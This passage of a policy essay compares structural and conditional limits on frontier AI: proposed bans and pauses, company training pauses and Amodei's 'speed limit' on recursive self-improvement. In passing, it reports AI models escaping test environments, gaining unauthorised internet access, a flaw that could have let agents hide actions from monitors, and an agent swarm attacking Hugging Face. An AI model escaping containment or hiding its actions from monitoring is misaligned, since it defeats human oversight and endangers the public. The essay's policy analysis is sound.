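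The definition of superintelligence largely determines how much of today's AI industry the ban would affect. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models on sale in 2026 might already fit that description, in which case the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. The Standard sets a much higher bar, AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, so a ban with that definition would leave far more of the industry alone.

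The pause has a weakness too. It would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by appointing nobody. A secretary opposed to the pause could shorten it by writing weak rules quickly, or could adjust the computing threshold, which the bill allows every year. According to The Standard, the House bill would also bar developers from fine-tuning covered systems during the pause. Unless the bill makes an exception, they could not retrain a released model to repair a dangerous flaw.

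Both versions of the bill were still in committee late in the year. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The bill would still need the signature of a president whose order rules out licensing, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

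Local voters have adopted structural limits more readily. According to a count Landes cites, the same elections included roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres, and voters passed about 33 restrictive ones. These measures limit where companies can build, and the communities that adopted them can lift them. But the voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results don't show support for a ban on superintelligence.

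Employees of AI companies also pressed for a slower pace, publishing an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Employees can't impose a limit themselves, but they can ask for one or refuse to work. The company or legislature that adopted a slower pace would decide how long it lasted and who could end it. Two months after the letter, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and linked to the letter, but he attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face breach.

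### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company suspended frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

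During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

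These were conditional limits, since an incident triggered each pause and repairs ended it. But OpenAI decided when to stop, which repairs were enough and when to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

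OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. That is a conditional limit on release, and it doesn't by itself stop the company from training a successor or using the model internally.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. In November 2026, the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the security and safety standards it must meet before training, and that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Like a conditional limit, the delay ends when safeguards are in place, but its only trigger was a standard that Anthropic chose to raise.

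| Limit | Who could impose it | How long it lasts | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* | Governments | Until scientists broadly agree on safety and the public strongly supports it | Governments |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Until development no longer carries catastrophic risks | The member states |
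| Pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | Congress | Until a new department has staff and rules | The department |
| Ban in the same bill | Congress | Permanently | Congress, by changing the law |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Beyond the planned October date | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

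The limits that took effect were short, and the company that imposed each one could also lift it. Longer limits that would bind everyone remained proposals. This pattern fits the view that structural limits are excluded in practice, but it fits equally well with a sceptic's view that such limits weren't adopted because they are bad ideas.

The pauses count against the second step of the exclusion argument, because both companies accepted safety measures that slowed them down, at least for a while. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. By November he was emphasising that Anthropic had sometimes given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. He evidently thinks a safety measure can be worth taking even if it leaves the company worse off commercially.

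### A speed limit from a company that opposes a pause

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he proposes a law with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model for this work. If the wait applies to every such model, even those that pass all their tests, it is a structural limit on speed.

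The limit would matter more as AI sped up development. Suppose a company needs nine months to build each generation of models and must then wait three months before starting the next. It produces one generation a year instead of one every nine months. If AI cut the building time to one month, the company would produce twelve generations a year without the rule and only three with it. However fast development became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow about 26.

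In practice the effect would be smaller, because the previous model could keep working during the wait. The rule also limits how often models improve, not by how much. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He may be right, but four large steps a year would still give evaluators more time for each step than twelve would.

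Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block both training and release when the risk is unacceptable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case control will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. If they are right that the danger can't be reliably judged, that is a reason to prefer structural limits, which don't depend on judging each model correctly.

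OpenAI's proposal is more ambiguous. It calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. The limit rises as safeguards improve, so the scheme works like a conditional limit, even though the first principle sounds structural. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the statement, calls the scheme a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if OpenAI decides when its own safeguards are sufficient, but a rising limit might hold a company back for years if an outside body could refuse to let it pass a threshold.

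Developers' public proposals may also differ from what they lobby for. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested writing the law the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it, which would test its position better than another essay would.

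### The case against structural limits

Opponents of structural limits most often point to the benefits people would lose. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even a short delay could mean that a patient like him dies before a cure arrives.

As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, about a sixth of the world's total. A one-year delay would then lead to ten million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put that chance at 10 to 20%. On his estimate, the delay would need to remove only about a hundredth of the danger.

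On the same assumptions, a 20-year ban would result in 200 million lives lost, so it would have to lower the chance by more than 2.5 percentage points. The argument from lost benefits is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause. It is also stronger against limits that take existing models away from doctors and researchers than against limits that apply only to new models.

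Another objection is that rival states might continue developing AI. If the United States stopped and China didn't, Americans might face the same dangers and lose their influence over the technology. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur. If that is right, all American developers could wait three months and keep at least half their lead. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a short delay, but a country that permanently banned development on its own would lose any lead it had. Sanders and Casar also want international agreements and export controls, but their ban would not wait for other countries to agree.

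Giansiracusa made a similar point about companies, saying that Elon Musk would never slow down. This is a good reason to doubt that a voluntary pause would work, but it is a poor objection to a law, because a law would bind Musk along with everyone else. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore addresses the demand to governments and urges them not to wait for another warning shot.

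Some opponents of limits fear the power needed to enforce them more than the AI they would restrain. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism", a world of decentralised experiment and competition, and "stasis", a world that values stability and control. Toner thinks many people in AI safety have leaned towards stasis. For example, they long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and in 2023 many of them favoured licences for training frontier models. She helped run two workshops that year on how licensing could work, and concluded that it wasn't feasible at the time.

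Toner doesn't think this settles the matter. AI systems could take over, people could use them to seize power, or humanity could gradually lose the ability to steer its future, and any of these would end dynamism too. But she writes that governments haven't succeeded if they prevent such disasters by massively concentrating power.

Her objection applies more to some limits than others. Licences can protect the companies that already hold them, and they require newcomers to justify themselves to a board. Limits on ownership would spread power. A cap on computing power is a simple rule that applies to everyone, which is closer to the understandable and enforceable commitments Postrel favours. But enforcing it would require monitoring the world's chips, and the danger of that monitoring depends on whether inspectors only count chips or can also see what people do with them.

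Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce and leave society unprepared if one dangerous system gets out. They would rather strengthen defences where the harm would occur. For instance, a laboratory that makes DNA to order can screen its orders, whichever AI model a customer has used.

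Their approach helps even if the worst fears are wrong, and it doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. But resilience works only if society survives the first serious failure and has time to learn from it. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have stopped the attack and that such forecasts have often been wrong. But if Amodei's forecast is even roughly right, defenders need time, and limiting the speed of AI development could give them more of it.

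That reply doesn't support a permanent cap, which might also deprive defenders of better tools. Whether slower development favours attackers or defenders is partly a technical question, so people on both sides might change their minds if someone found a way to answer it.

### When an omission is a judgement

People who have considered these objections may reasonably decide against structural limits. Readers can distinguish that decision from an oversight by checking whether a document names the limit, gives reasons for rejecting it and states what would change its authors' minds. British government impact assessments often do part of this by listing several options, including doing nothing, and estimating the costs and benefits of each. A similar paper on frontier AI could compare a cap, a licence and the present arrangements, and show who would bear the costs of each.

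Amodei's November essay partly meets this standard. He considers a pause and rejects it because of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But those reasons are mainly about whether a pause is desirable and do little to show that it is infeasible. He also doesn't say in the essay what evidence would convince him that AI can't be built safely. Critics can at least dispute his reasons, which they can't do with a document that never mentions a pause.

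If a document doesn't mention limits, its drafting history may show whether anyone considered them. If an early draft of the Bletchley Declaration had contained a cap that delegates struck out, its absence from the final text would reflect a decision. If no draft contained a cap and nobody raised the idea, the omission may not reflect any judgement about limits.
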